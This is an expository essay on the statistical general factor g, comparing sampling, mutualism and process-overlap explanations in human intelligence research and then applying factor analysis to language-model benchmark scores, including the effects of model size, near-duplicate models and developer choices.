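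Suppose there are 1,000 elements, all equally important. Test 1 uses 81% of them and test 2 uses 64%. If the two selections are independent, we expect 0.81 × 0.64 × 1,000, or about 518, of the elements to be in both. By the dice formula, the correlation is 518 ÷ √(810 × 640) = 0.72. The number of elements cancels out, so in general:

expected *r* = √(share of the first test × share of the second test)

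If we add a third test with a share of 49% and a fourth with 36%, the six expected correlations are 0.72, 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Spearman's theory gave the same correlations for four tests with g loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the tetrad differences are again zero. Each share is the square of the corresponding loading. Spearman would interpret this number as the proportion of the test's variance due to g, and Thomson as the proportion of the mind that the test uses.

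These are averages over many random selections. With 1,000 elements, the results of a single selection typically differ from them by less than 0.02, and with only 100 elements by up to about 0.06. About 91 of the 1,000 elements would enter all four tests, but tests can correlate without elements common to all of them. If ten tests each used half of the elements, only about one element in a thousand would enter all ten, and any two tests would still correlate at 0.5.

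Shalizi simulated a variant of this model in which 1,000 people each had 2,766 independent abilities and took 11 tests. Only three of the abilities entered every test. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance and passed a standard statistical test of whether one factor was enough. The average share over a thousand runs was 29%. Real batteries fail that statistical test, so the model's main problem, as he points out, is that it fits a single factor too well. Thomson later suggested that education and experience organize the elements into pools or clusters, which would produce group factors and correct the fit, but this makes the theory harder to refute.

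In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list three objections to the theory by Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, who both defended g. First, some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they presumably use few elements. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. The first two objections assume that we can tell which elements a test uses by looking at it, which is doubtful. The third is more serious, because damage to elements that many tests share should lower many scores at once.

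Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson merely cut g into pieces. Chance alone does not make tests correlate; Thomson's elements must also be useful in any kind of test, and Tredoux argues that such an element is already a small piece of general ability. Cyril Burt made much the same argument in 1940, saying that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if someone insists that it consists of grains.

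The arithmetic largely supports them. Each person's total across all 1,000 elements correlates with the four tests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, exactly the g loadings. Among people with the same total, the tests would on average not correlate at all. Thomson's model therefore contains a g, the total, and he described g as "the whole mind". But the total is a sum of independent elements. Two people can reach the same total with different strengths, and improving one element helps only with the tests that use it. If causal g exists, people with the same g have the same amount of one thing, and more of it helps with every test.

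### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, *mutualism*, which they borrowed from models of animal populations. A lake with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, because each helps sustain the others. Similarly, a good short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they develop.

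In the model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Without help from the others, it would stop at a limit set by the person's biology. The other abilities raise its final level:

final level = own limit + sum of (strength of link × final level of each other ability)

The main simulation had sixteen abilities, each with an average limit of 3, and every link had a strength of 0.05. An average ability ends up at 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. The limits are independent, so a person with a high limit for memory is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning.

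Solving the sixteen equations together shows that, apart from a constant multiplier, each ability's final level is its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all sixteen limits. Every ability includes that sum, so any two of them correlate at about 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and got correlations close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well. In a second simulation, meant to represent causal g, the abilities had no links between them but their limits correlated at 0.5. The factor analysis looked almost the same.

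The model can also produce group factors. When links had a strength of 0.08 within four sets of abilities and 0.02 between the sets, the simulated data fitted four group factors with a general factor above them. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when about a fifth of the links were harmful.

Unlike sampling theory, mutualism implies that tests would still correlate if psychologists could measure each elementary process separately. It also implies that the general factor should be weak early in life and strengthen later, and that a baby's scores should poorly predict the adult's. Consistent with that last prediction, a classic study by Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years and at 18. But tests for babies measure different things from tests for adults, so the result is also compatible with a causal g.

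*Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested whether the general factor strengthens with age, using data from 5,200 people aged between 2.5 and 90. The factor grew slightly stronger up to about age 10, but differences in how many tests each age group took seemed to explain much or all of the increase. This is only weak evidence against mutualism, because the strengthening could happen before age 2.5. When van der Maas and colleagues raised the strength of the links from 0.05 to 0.065, the general factor reached full strength before average scores had begun to rise.

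### Tests that share executive processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory* in 2016. It is related to sampling theory, but its elements are not interchangeable. Some are *executive processes*, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, which people need for verbal, numerical and spatial problems. Others are specific to one kind of material. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, tests of all kinds correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes, and similar tests form clusters because they also share specific ones.

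The theory also treats the executive processes as a bottleneck. Someone with excellent spatial ability may still fail a spatial problem because they lose track of the steps. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of meeting a problem's executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting its spatial demands, and must meet both to solve it. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and even perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 50%.

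If weak executive processes hold people back on every kind of test, scores on different tests should correlate more strongly in groups with lower ability. Spearman reported this pattern, but later studies have not found it consistently. Simulations by Kovacs and Conway show that data generated without any single general ability can still fit a model with a general factor at the top. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore regard IQ as a summary of several specific abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarizes many prices, rather than as a measurement of a single ability.

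In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), Deary, Cox and Ritchie reply that "executive processes" may be little more than a new name for g. Researchers identify these processes with tests much like those that measure g, and some studies find that working memory and reasoning are nearly the same. Deary and his colleagues also object that Kovacs and Conway never say how much of g the overlap should explain. Both criticisms seem fair. The theory would be easier to test if researchers could measure a task's executive demands independently of its correlations with other tasks.

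The four explanations differ most clearly in what they predict beyond the correlations themselves.

| Explanation | Why tests correlate | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Causal g | One capacity affects every test | Some single property of people matches g almost perfectly |
| Sampling | Tests happen to use many of the same small elements | Tests that used entirely separate elements would not correlate |
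| Mutualism | Each ability helps others to develop | An early gain in one ability later spreads to others, even if they share no processes |
| Process overlap | Many tests need the same few executive processes | A test's correlations depend on its executive demands, and are higher where those processes are weak |

### Replies from the defenders of g

Large, varied batteries yield nearly the same g, as they did for the Dutch seamen. Defenders of causal g point to this agreement, and it is good evidence that g does not depend much on which tests a psychologist picks. But sampling theory predicts the same agreement, so it does not favour a single cause. Any large, varied battery will cover most of the elements in roughly the same proportions, so its general factor will be close to the total of all the elements.

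Biological evidence could in principle do more to decide between Spearman and Thomson. Deary, Cox and Ritchie report that the general health of the brain's connecting white matter accounts for about 10% of the variance in g, and that adding other brain measures raises this to about 20%, at least in older people. These findings show that g is connected to the brain, but they leave about 80% of the variance unexplained, and the explained part comes from several measures. Deary, Cox and Ritchie think that g may itself result from many aspects of biology, some of them unrelated to one another. They accept that neither statistical nor biological evidence can currently settle the question.

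Twin studies put the *heritability* of g and of IQ, meaning the share of variation within the groups studied that genetic differences account for, at between 0.5 and 0.8. Shalizi prefers a lower estimate of 0.34 for IQ, but his main objection is that heritability, whatever the figure, doesn't show that g is a single cause. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum would be heritable too, though meaningless. In the same way, a g made up of thousands of independent, partly genetic elements would be heritable.

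Rival explanations have more trouble accounting for the fact that tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could not reproduce this pattern with entirely independent genetic influences on the limits of each ability. They had to let those influences correlate slightly, at between 0.01 and 0.09. Correlations this weak are far from a single cause, but the explanation still assumes that some genetic influences are shared.

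The large number of genes involved doesn't refute causal g either. A commenter on dynomight's post, tailcalled, compares g to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, but its temperature has the same effects whatever the source. Thousands of genes might similarly act through one property of the brain. If they did, each gene's effects on different tests should be proportional to the tests' g loadings. Such a pattern would be much better evidence for causal g than heritability is, although a gene that affected a great many of Thomson's elements at once would produce it too.

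Finally, g predicts school results and job performance, and van der Maas and colleagues don't object to using it for that. But an index can predict without being a cause. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. It would probably predict success in life better than IQ does, but nobody would think it measured a single capacity.

Some of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. A LessWrong post, also called *g, a statistical myth*, presents Shalizi's essay alongside a reply by Dalliard, a defender of g. Dalliard argues that whether people can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence does not depend on what happens in the brain. Shalizi would accept much of this, since he objects to inferring a cause from the scale.

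### What could decide between them

Correlations show that mental abilities are not all unrelated, and that a single factor plus test-specific abilities is too simple an explanation. But they can't distinguish between explanations that imply the same correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable, even though they describe the brain in radically different ways. A larger sample would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of the same correlations.

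Other features of the scores might better show whether there is one cause or many. In his note *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at where people's results lie once chance error has been removed. With a single factor, the results should fall along a line, whereas with thousands of elements they could scatter in every direction. But this would work only if everything specific to a test were error. If people also have real skills at particular tests, as Spearman believed, their results would scatter under his theory too.

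Experiments that change an ability are more promising, provided the change is narrow. Raising causal g by one standard deviation would raise the four example tests by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. Under sampling theory, a treatment that improved every element equally, as better nutrition might, would raise the tests in the same proportions, so a broad improvement can't distinguish the two theories. Improving only a few elements can distinguish them, because under sampling theory it would raise scores on some tests and leave others unchanged.

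In the mutualism model with sixteen abilities, raising the limit of one ability would eventually raise each of the other fifteen by a sixth as much as it raises that ability. Process overlap theory implies that strengthening an executive process would help with verbal, numerical and spatial tests, while teaching vocabulary would help mainly with vocabulary.

Such experiments are difficult to interpret. Practice can raise test scores without improving the underlying ability, so researchers need to measure each ability with several unpractised tests and keep measuring long enough to see whether gains spread. Factor loadings are a poor guide to which ability to train. Van der Maas and colleagues ran two further simulations, making one process the strongest influence on all the others in the first and the one most strongly influenced by them in the second. That process had the highest g loading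 in both simulations, but training it would help the other abilities much more in the first.

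## The general factor in language-model benchmark scores

Spearman's arithmetic can be applied to language models as well as people. If the rows of a score matrix are models and the columns are benchmarks, then correlations, loadings, rotation and the rules for deciding how many factors to keep all work as they do for schoolchildren's test scores.

The rows, each of which represents a language model, are more of a problem. A language model is a large file of numbers, called *parameters*, whose values come from training. Anyone who has the file can copy it, train it a little further (*fine-tuning*) and publish the result under a new name, so a thousand rows may contain far fewer than a thousand independent models. Researchers also use whichever models somebody has already run on enough benchmarks, rather than drawing them at random from a population, as they might draw adults from an electoral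 register.

### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published what seems to have been the first factor analysis of language models. They used the scores of only 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. The team chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language-modelling tasks mostly measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

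Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", but their results also contain a large general factor. Their three factors correlated at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, and the average correlation of 0.56 among the 27 tasks means that the first principal component explains at least 57% of the variance.

Three factors are also a lot to extract from data on 29 models, and Burnell and colleagues warned that the fit was poor. Their published factor scores depend heavily on a few models. Two versions of the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58 on reasoning. The next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. Those two versions account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, and one very small model, text-ada-001, accounts for more than half of the variance in the language modelling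 scores. A second analysis, with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, also found three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

However, instruction tuning is a plausible reason for the separate language-modelling factor. This further training teaches a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). A single general factor cannot represent a change that raises some scores and lowers others.

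In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They removed near-copies in several steps, the last of which compared names and parameter counts, and kept 591 models. They chose twelve tests to represent four broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73.

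The four abilities did not appear as separate factors. The second-order model that Ilić and Gignac had planned produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data badly. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. In this model the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and every test loaded on it at 0.64 or more.

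The final model's good fit would be more impressive if Ilić and Gignac had predicted it, and the choice of tests favoured a strong general factor. Nine of the twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The three tests of specialized knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which resembles the practice Spearman complained of in 1927.

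### Achievement or intelligence?

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". In an earlier paper, Gignac and a colleague, Szodorai, had defined an artificial system's intelligence as its maximal capacity to complete *novel* tasks. They suggested that current language models may show only "artificial achievement", because they may not meet all the criteria for intelligence. Similarly, a history examination measures what a pupil has learned, and a pupil who has studied the answers can get full marks without being good at unfamiliar problems. A model's training data, which includes a large share of all published text, may cover much of the material that MMLU tests.

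A strong general factor doesn't help decide between the two. Marks will correlate across subjects if some pupils revise more than others for all their subjects, and the examination results of the 70,000 English children did have a general factor. Ilić and Gignac left the question open. They also thought that a claim of general intelligence would need spatial tests as well as verbal ones, and none of their twelve tests was spatial.

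### Six structures for 4,287 open models

The most thorough comparison so far, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), uses answers to individual questions instead of total scores. It covers 4,287 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. The leaderboard's six benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew small random samples of questions from each benchmark, fitted six structures to each sample and combined the results.

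The table shows the median across the samples for two of their measures. The *comparative fit index* is 1 if a structure reproduces the correlations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than assuming that nothing correlates. Analysts usually want at least 0.95. The other measure is the chance that, among answers held back from the analysis, the structure gives a higher predicted probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

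| Structure | Comparative fit index | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Second-order | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The assumption that the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities cannot explain why questions from different benchmarks correlate. A single general factor fits much better, and adding a specific factor for each benchmark improves the fit further. Hardy and colleagues preferred this ordinary bifactor model to a more flexible version, which reproduced the correlations best but predicted the held-back answers badly.

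That choice is reasonable but uncertain. The second-order structure is a restricted version of the correlated-factors structure, with only nine fewer quantities to estimate, yet it predicted far better. Overfitting seems unlikely to cause such a large gap with thousands of language models, so some of the gap may come from how the software estimated the scores. The bifactor structure also falls well short of the 0.95 threshold on one common test of fit, although it passes another. Every structure underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

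In a further check, shuffling the labels that assign each question to a benchmark lowered the bifactor model's fit index by only about 0.05, compared with 0.23 for the model with unrelated factors. Once a model includes a general factor, knowing which benchmark a question comes from adds fairly little.

### Which benchmarks measure something of their own?

The bifactor model gives each benchmark a specific factor for whatever its questions share beyond the general factor. If a benchmark measures a distinct ability, the same models should do unusually well on different samples of its questions. The reliability of the specific factor measures this consistency. The table compares that reliability with the benchmark's reliability in an analysis without a general factor.

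| Benchmark | What the questions require | Reliability without a general factor | Reliability of the specific factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard school mathematics | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | Informal reasoning in several steps | 0.32 | 0.29 |
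| GPQA | Graduate-level expert knowledge | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Instruction following and mathematics keep most of their reliability after accounting for the general factor, so two models with the same general score can differ reliably on either. BIG-Bench Hard loses most of its reliability, which means that it mainly measures what the other benchmarks also measure. MMLU-Pro loses nearly as much. The figures for MuSR and GPQA are low because those samples of questions were unreliable to begin with, so they provide little evidence about whether graduate-level science, for example, is a separate ability. Using every question in a benchmark would give higher reliabilities throughout.

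Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the specific factor for instruction following. This was the largest effect of any kind of tuning on a benchmark's specific factor. Several kinds of tuning were also associated with consistently higher or lower scores on the mathematics factor, but none had a clear relationship with the factor for BIG-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues conclude that gains on BIG-Bench Hard come from the general factor, and they question pursuing higher scores on benchmarks designed mainly to be difficult.

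### Only one of the top models stays at the top

The leaderboard ranks models by their average score on the six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues ranked them again by the general factor. The two rankings agreed well overall, with a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1% on the general factor, while 64% of those in the bottom 1% stayed in the bottom 1%.

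Some reshuffling at the top is inevitable because the leading models have similar scores, and a model with the highest average out of thousands has probably had some luck or is unusually strong on one or two benchmarks. If disagreements between the rankings were spread evenly, a correlation of 0.86 would keep nearly half of the top 1%, or about 20 models, in that group. Only one stayed, which suggests that something affected the top models in particular. Many leaderboard entries are variants of a few original models, so a change in the score of one may move a whole cluster. The analysis that produced the general-factor scores also accounted for each model's size, tuning and submitter, so the change does not come only from removing skill at particular benchmarks.

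The result gives someone choosing a model good reason to ignore small differences near the top of a leaderboard, but not to prefer the general-factor ranking for every purpose. A company that needs a model to follow precise instructions should care about that skill whether or not it belongs to the general factor.

These are open models on an older leaderboard, with submissions up to March 2025. The leading models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are missing, and the average score on the mathematics benchmark was only 12%. The ranking result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

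### One factor, eight factors and "Claudiness"

Other recent analyses include models that companies offer only as a service. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used results for 156 models on ten common benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

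Haznitrama and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the benchmarks, which largely repeat one another. They built their own benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three psychological tests: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but the score on the picture version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). Ten models are too few to establish that visual reasoning is a separate ability, but the contrast shows why a single factor found across existing benchmarks need not extend to a new one.

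At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings:

- general language understanding
- judging whether one sentence follows from another
- reading long documents
- truthful generation that follows instructions
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgment
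- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Some of these factors are much better supported than others. Eight tasks load on the factor for long documents at 0.79 or more. But no task loads above 0.4 on the factors for social and ethical judgment or following instructions, so neither factor accounts for more than about 15% of the variance in any task's scores. The factors' names can also be misleading. MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, loads mainly on the factor for judging whether one sentence follows from another, not on the one for specialist knowledge.

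Maimon and colleagues tested the eight factors by removing a random 30% of the models, repeating this five times, and the factors changed little. This is some evidence that the factors are more than noise, although any two of the samples share many models. When the researchers fitted the factors to older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the error was three to four times as large as for the older models. Factors from one generation of models may therefore need revision for the next.

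Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a result between these. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress and combines 39 benchmarks into one capability index. In the scores behind the index, the first principal component accounted for about half of the variance. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on this component all had positive weights of similar size. They cover science questions, programming and mathematics, among other subjects.

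The second component was only just distinguishable from random data in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates software or carries out office work, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that it reflects Anthropic's priorities in training. If so, this component describes a developer's choices more than a basic ability. Thurstone gave a similar warning that a factor can come from how an investigator assembled the subjects.

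### Why the number of factors ranges from one to eight

The analyses differ in almost every respect that affects the answer.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | How the number of factors was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | One general factor and one group factor |
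| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and a threshold of 85% of the variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | One general factor and six specific factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Parallel analysis | One component and a doubtful second |

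The rule for how many factors to keep probably matters most. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which is far too lenient for a table with 60 rows and 44 columns. If we filled such a table with random numbers, about 18 components would pass the rule, and the largest would have an eigenvalue above 3. Real data leave less room for noise because the strong factors take up most of the variance, but some of the weaker factors could still be due to chance. Parallel analysis compares the factors with those from random data, and each analysis that used it found one clear factor. It can also keep too few factors, as it did with the two vocabulary tests and two shape tests.

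Rotation hides some of the agreement between the studies. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, then rotated them so that each task would load mainly on a few. This spreads any general factor across the eight, so their result is consistent with a general factor, just as the different descriptions of the vocabulary and shape tests were consistent with one another.

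An ability can appear as a factor only if several tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues found a factor for predicting text because they included four tasks that measure it, while most later studies included none. A set of 44 tasks can include several reading tests and several tests of specialist knowledge, and each group can form its own factor. A set of ten popular benchmarks may contain only one test of each kind, and then whatever is distinctive about that test looks like noise.

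The range of models also matters, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.45 among models of similar overall strength, and each has a variance of 1 in that group. If we add much weaker and much stronger models, differences in overall strength might add another 1 to the variance of each test and 1 to the *covariance*, the amount by which the two vary together. The correlation becomes:

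*r* = (0.45 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.725

Including a wider range of models in a table of benchmark scores makes the scores on different tests correlate much more strongly, so a general factor will dominate the table even though no individual model has changed. The 29 models in the 2023 study ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters. A table of only the best current models would probably have a weaker general factor and be more likely to show separate ones.

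Missing scores are another difficulty, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If a strong model has never been tested on video, it is assigned an average of other strong models' video scores, which hides any particular weakness at video. This tends to enlarge the first component. It could also exaggerate the similarity between models in the same family, since the models most similar to one version of Claude are often other versions of Claude.

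Near-copies of a model affect the number of factors found because statistical methods treat every row as independent. In random data with ten columns, the largest component has an eigenvalue of nearly 2 if there are 40 rows, but only about 1.1 if there are 4,000. A component with an eigenvalue of 1.2 would therefore be judged real in the larger table and noise in the smaller one. If the 4,000 rows are really variants of 40 original models, the threshold for 40 rows is the better one to use. Peculiarities of a popular model with hundreds of variants can also show up as a factor.

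Hardy and colleagues accounted for who submitted each model when they studied the effects of size and tuning, but not when they compared the six structures. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models, removing fewer of the near-copies, and the results hardly changed. Near-copies therefore threaten claims about small extra factors more than claims about the large general factor.

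### A larger share than in people

In people, g accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance on a varied set of tests. In language models, the general factor accounts for about half in Epoch AI's data, 66% in the sample of 591 models and 75% in the sample of 156. These figures differ partly because of the methods used. Epoch AI's figure is for a principal component, which overstates the shared variance, while the other two are for common factors. The twelve tests of Ilić and Gignac have an average correlation of 0.73, so their first principal component would account for at least 75% of the variance. Even so, the general factor is usually larger in language models than in people.

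More accurate measurement explains some of the difference. A model can answer 10,000 questions without getting tired or bored, and the median reliability of the twelve tests was 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises the models' average correlation from 0.73 to 0.75, and the usual human range from 0.45–0.50 to 0.51–0.57. Ilić and Gignac think the human reliability is closer to 0.75 or 0.80 in practice, but even a reliability of 0.75 would raise the human correlation to at most 0.67, still below the models' corrected average.

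The tests for models are also more alike. All twelve consisted of written questions, whereas human batteries include puzzles with shapes, memory tasks and tests of speed. The verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, are a fairer comparison. Those correlations are still below 0.73, but the difference is about half the size.

The range of models could explain the rest of the gap. Psychologists usually compare people with others of the same age. If they tested five-year-olds and adults together, the adults would score higher on almost everything, and the general factor would be very large. A table of language models is more like that mixed group, because it includes small and large models from different years. In the calculation above, mixing weak and strong test-takers raised a correlation of 0.45, which is typical of people, to about 0.73, the average for language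 models. A moderate amount of mixing would therefore be enough to explain the gap, although the calculation does not prove that it does.

A larger share of variance explained by the general factor would not show that the models have more general abilities, because the calculation leaves out any ability that all of them lack. If every model scored zero on a test of spatial reasoning, the scores would have no variance and no correlations with other tests, so the analyst would have to drop that test. The general factor could then account for 75% of the variance in the remaining tests, even though every model lacked an ability that most people have.

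## What the general factor in AI scores reflects

A single general factor, g, accounts for half or more of the variance in language models' benchmark scores. As with people, this statistical pattern need not be caused by a single general ability. Several things could produce it.

| Candidate | Why scores on different tests would correlate |
|---|---|
| A shared capacity | Some models have more of one ability that every task needs |
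| Model size | Models with more parameters do better at almost everything |
| Release date | Newer models benefit from improvements of every kind |
| Training data | Some models have learned from more or better material on every subject |
| Developers' choices | Some companies can afford to work on every subject at once |

The candidate explanations overlap. Extra parameters might give a model more of a capacity that many tasks require, and newer models have usually learned from more data. Nearly every language model is a *transformer*, a type of neural network, and most have learned from many of the same web pages. These common features can't explain the correlations by themselves, because correlations come from differences between models. A shared design can only help explain why a difference in size or data affects so many tasks at once.

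### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Greg Burnham, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis that found "Claudiness", contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise this one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that developers must improve separately. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

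The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialized programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores can show the same correlations in both worlds. Suppose that in the contingent world each developer divides its budget evenly among all the abilities, and that differences in budget account for 73% of the variance on each test. Each test then correlates with budget at √0.73, or about 0.85, and any two tests correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found. If differences in a single ability account for 73% of the variance on each test in the deep world, any two tests again correlate at 0.73. Factor analysis finds one strong factor in both cases, although in the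 contingent world that factor measures spending.

Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on software work did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy investment in specialized data, including training exercises for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. But developers might make this investment even if the training also improved other abilities.

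He suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. Benchmarks that the best models fail may also attract more attention, which would bias the choice.

The answer affects what to expect from future models. In the contingent world, models can keep improving in every area as long as developers can pay for data and computing power in each one, but work on one area would do little to improve the others. In the deep world, work on profitable tasks would also improve models at tasks that nobody had paid for.

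### How much does size explain?

Model size is the easiest possible explanation to check, because developers of open models publish their parameter counts. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to recognizing sarcasm. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each score from the model's size. The average correlation between what was left over was 0.48.

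A simple formula shows roughly what this drop implies. For two tests that are equally related to size:

correlation after removing size = (original correlation − share of variance due to size) ÷ (1 − share of variance due to size)

If size accounts for 31% of the variance on each test, controlling for it reduces a correlation of 0.64 to 0.33 ÷ 0.69, or 0.48. Size would have to account for 64% of the variance to reduce the correlation to zero. In Kearns's data it accounted for between 12% and 52%, depending on the task. Size therefore explains a substantial part of the general factor, but far from all of it. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in the amount of training, because parameter counts are an imperfect measure of scale. A small recent model may have been trained on much more text than a large old one.

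Kearns goes further, concluding that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. He compared an ordinary five-factor model with his "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI system's size influences the factors. In the ordinary model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and the next for 16%. In the structured model, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%, and a smaller one for 14%. He took this more even split as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

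Kearns's own results suggest a different explanation. The structured model also transforms the scores with a logistic curve, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. If we ignore the model's allowance for guessing, a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. When Kearns used the transformation but left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. So the transformation is enough to split the dominant factor, even without size.

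The new factors are also related to size, which accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance, compared with 47% for the dominant factor in the ordinary model. Parameter counts therefore leave more than half of the dominant factor's variance unexplained. According to Kearns, size explained only 25% of the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample. Because Kearns allowed his factors to correlate, an analyst could still place a general factor above them, as Thurstone did with his primary abilities.

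The three factors may partly sort tasks by difficulty. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and begins to rise in fairly small models. The second includes sarcasm and judgments about causes, and begins to rise in larger models. The third is mostly present in the largest models and covers tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them.

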